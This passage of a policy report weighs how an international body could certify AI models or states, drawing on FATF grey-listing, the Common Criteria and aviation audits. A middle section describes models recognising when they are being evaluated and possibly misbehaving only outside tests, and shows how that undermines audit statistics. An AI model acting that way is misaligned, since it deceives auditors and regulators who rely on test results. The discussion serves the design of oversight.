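| Study | Countries | Years | Estimated fall in inflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 81, of which 28 on the grey list at some point | 2000–2017 | 7.6 percent |
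| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 on the grey list at some point | 2000–2024 | 1.3 to 2.6 percent |

The larger estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Only about 0.7 percent of the observations in Kida and Paetzold's data came from periods around a listing, and the estimate fell to 4.8 percent when they used only the quarters just before and after each listing. Both studies used statistical methods that choose among many other possible influences, such as American interest rates.

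Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows immediately before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. Bank inflows fell by 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9 percent in advanced ones. If AI certification worked similarly, losing a certificate would hurt a country like Merova more than a rich country, and Merova might not get all its customers back after regaining it.

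However, an analysis with a fuller record of listings found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. This is possibly because banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so a warning about the whole country adds little information. The newer quarterly estimates make some effect on inflows plausible, but its size is uncertain.

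States may respond to the fear of losing money even if the actual loss is small. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that FATF's listings significantly increased the number of states that criminalise terrorist financing.

A country can pass laws against money laundering without catching the people who do it. Lagarda and Verastegui measured formal financial flows, not money laundering, and some money may have moved to cryptocurrency or informal channels. FATF now also assesses whether a country's system works in practice, against eleven outcomes, and Trager and colleagues want an AI organisation to do something similar. Without such an assessment, Tessen could copy Corvia's law, appoint a regulator with three staff and receive the same certificate.

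FATF also benefits because thousands of banks already have compliance departments, and many update their risk systems when its list changes. An AI body would lack this advantage at first, and would need cloud providers, chip suppliers or public buyers to respond to its list in the same way.

### Common Criteria: accepting another country's tests

The Common Criteria are security requirements for products such as firewalls and smart-card chips. Under an arrangement that began in 1998, governments accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer needs only one evaluation to sell in many countries. More than thirty countries take part, but fewer than twenty issue certificates. Malaysia, which issues certificates, and Pakistan, which accepts them, have both signed the WAICO agreement. China and Russia do not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement.

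Before a country can issue certificates that the others accept, experts from existing members watch its certifiers at work. Even then, members accept certificates only up to a certain depth of evaluation. The limit used to be the fourth of seven levels. In 2014 members lowered it to the second for products without a jointly agreed specification, because deeper evaluations were slow and hard to compare. A smaller group of European countries still accept one another's certificates at higher levels.

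Thorough evaluations can also miss serious flaws. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so a company that installs an urgent security update may end up with a safer product that is no longer the certified version. Members have a procedure for small changes, but large changes need a new evaluation. AI developers change their products much more often than chipmakers do.

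### What an AI certificate can attest

A developer can replace a chatbot's model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools in an afternoon. Any of these changes may make earlier test results unreliable.

For an open-weight model, a certificate could include a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Merova could use it to confirm that it had downloaded the tested version. If its engineers then retrained the model on Merovan farmers' questions, the certificate would no longer apply. With a closed model, Merova could not check the file and would have to trust the developer that it was the tested version.

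Models can also recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that one model considered it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but auditors can no longer assume that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the model acts the same way in use, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time. But suppose the model misbehaves only in situations it does not classify as tests, and it classifies 96 percent of the auditor's tests correctly. Then only about 12 of the 300 tests are informative, and the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves in less than about 22 percent of the situations it does not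 classify as tests. The auditor would need 7,500 tests to bring that limit back down to 1 percent.

Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal which tests it had recognised, but a model does not always write down everything that affects its answer.

Certifying a state is also difficult because its regulator has to know who is training large models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules or voluntary arrangements adopted in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own use of computing power. The US government revoked its reporting order in January 2025.

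Some tools for independent checks already exist. Software that analyses a data centre's power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that tries to disguise its work. Meters built into the chips would be more useful for a treaty, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. An organisation that opened in 2027 could not rely on them until between 2032 and 2035.

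#### Processes, incidents and repeated tests

One response is to certify how a developer works instead of how a model behaves. Cihon and colleagues recommend building certificates around governance requirements, such as ethics training for developers, that stay useful as the technology changes, and updating the technical requirements more often. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach. An auditor can check whether a company tests each new version, records the results and gives someone the authority to stop a release, but a process certificate is still weak evidence about any particular product.

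Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal problems with a model that behaves well only in tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But companies may withhold reports if they could lose their certificate as a result. American aviation partly addresses a similar problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for those who promptly report unintentional violations. An AI organisation could likewise exclude incident reports from certification decisions, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing.

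Repeating tests would help when models change, especially if auditors ran them without warning and used tasks copied from real work. Car regulation offers a precedent. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel vehicles could detect a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU began to require road tests for new car models in 2017. The AI equivalent would be to examine a sample of a model's actual work, with customers' private data removed.

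These methods cover different gaps, so a sensible certificate would combine them and expire when the developer made a major change. The certifier could attest that a named version had passed named tests on a given date and that the company had a working system for finding and fixing problems, but could not honestly promise that the model was safe in every use.

### What each form could run, and what bodies plan

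A forum is well suited to an arrangement in which countries accept certificates issued by other countries. The Common Criteria arrangement works largely through committees of national officials, while laboratories and national certifiers do the testing. Merova could join as a country that accepts certificates but issues none, so it would not need its own laboratory. The forum would still have to check the countries that issue certificates, because companies would otherwise seek certification in the least strict one.

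An agency could help members qualify. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later recorded the safety concern as resolved. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would go further by having the organisation inspect companies for states that asked. But the same agency should not both prepare a country for an audit and decide whether it passes, because a failure would reflect badly on the agency's work.

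In a technological sphere, the certificate could be a condition for buying chips, connecting to a shared cloud or bidding for public contracts. This would give the certificate real force, but also give the sponsor a new way to pressure countries. A sponsor that controlled both the standard and the chips could fail a country for political reasons and call it a technical decision. Publishing the findings and allowing independent appeals would make this harder.

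Few AI bodies have developed any of these approaches very far. The EU has the most developed system, but its AI Act lets developers of many high-risk products, including hiring software, assess their own compliance. The OECD publishes companies' accounts of how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, but it does not audit those accounts.

WAICO's founding agreement and reported work priorities do not mention certification. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for widely accepted standards and a framework centred on the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the paper and also co-wrote the proposal for jurisdictional certification, so people involved in Chinese-hosted discussions already know the idea.

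WAICO could most easily begin by encouraging members to accept existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and by paying to train local auditors. Certifying states would be much harder because WAICO has no power to inspect, and its Council could have to decide by a two-thirds vote whether a fellow member had failed. WAICO would also have to judge China, which hosts the organisation and sells AI systems to many other members.
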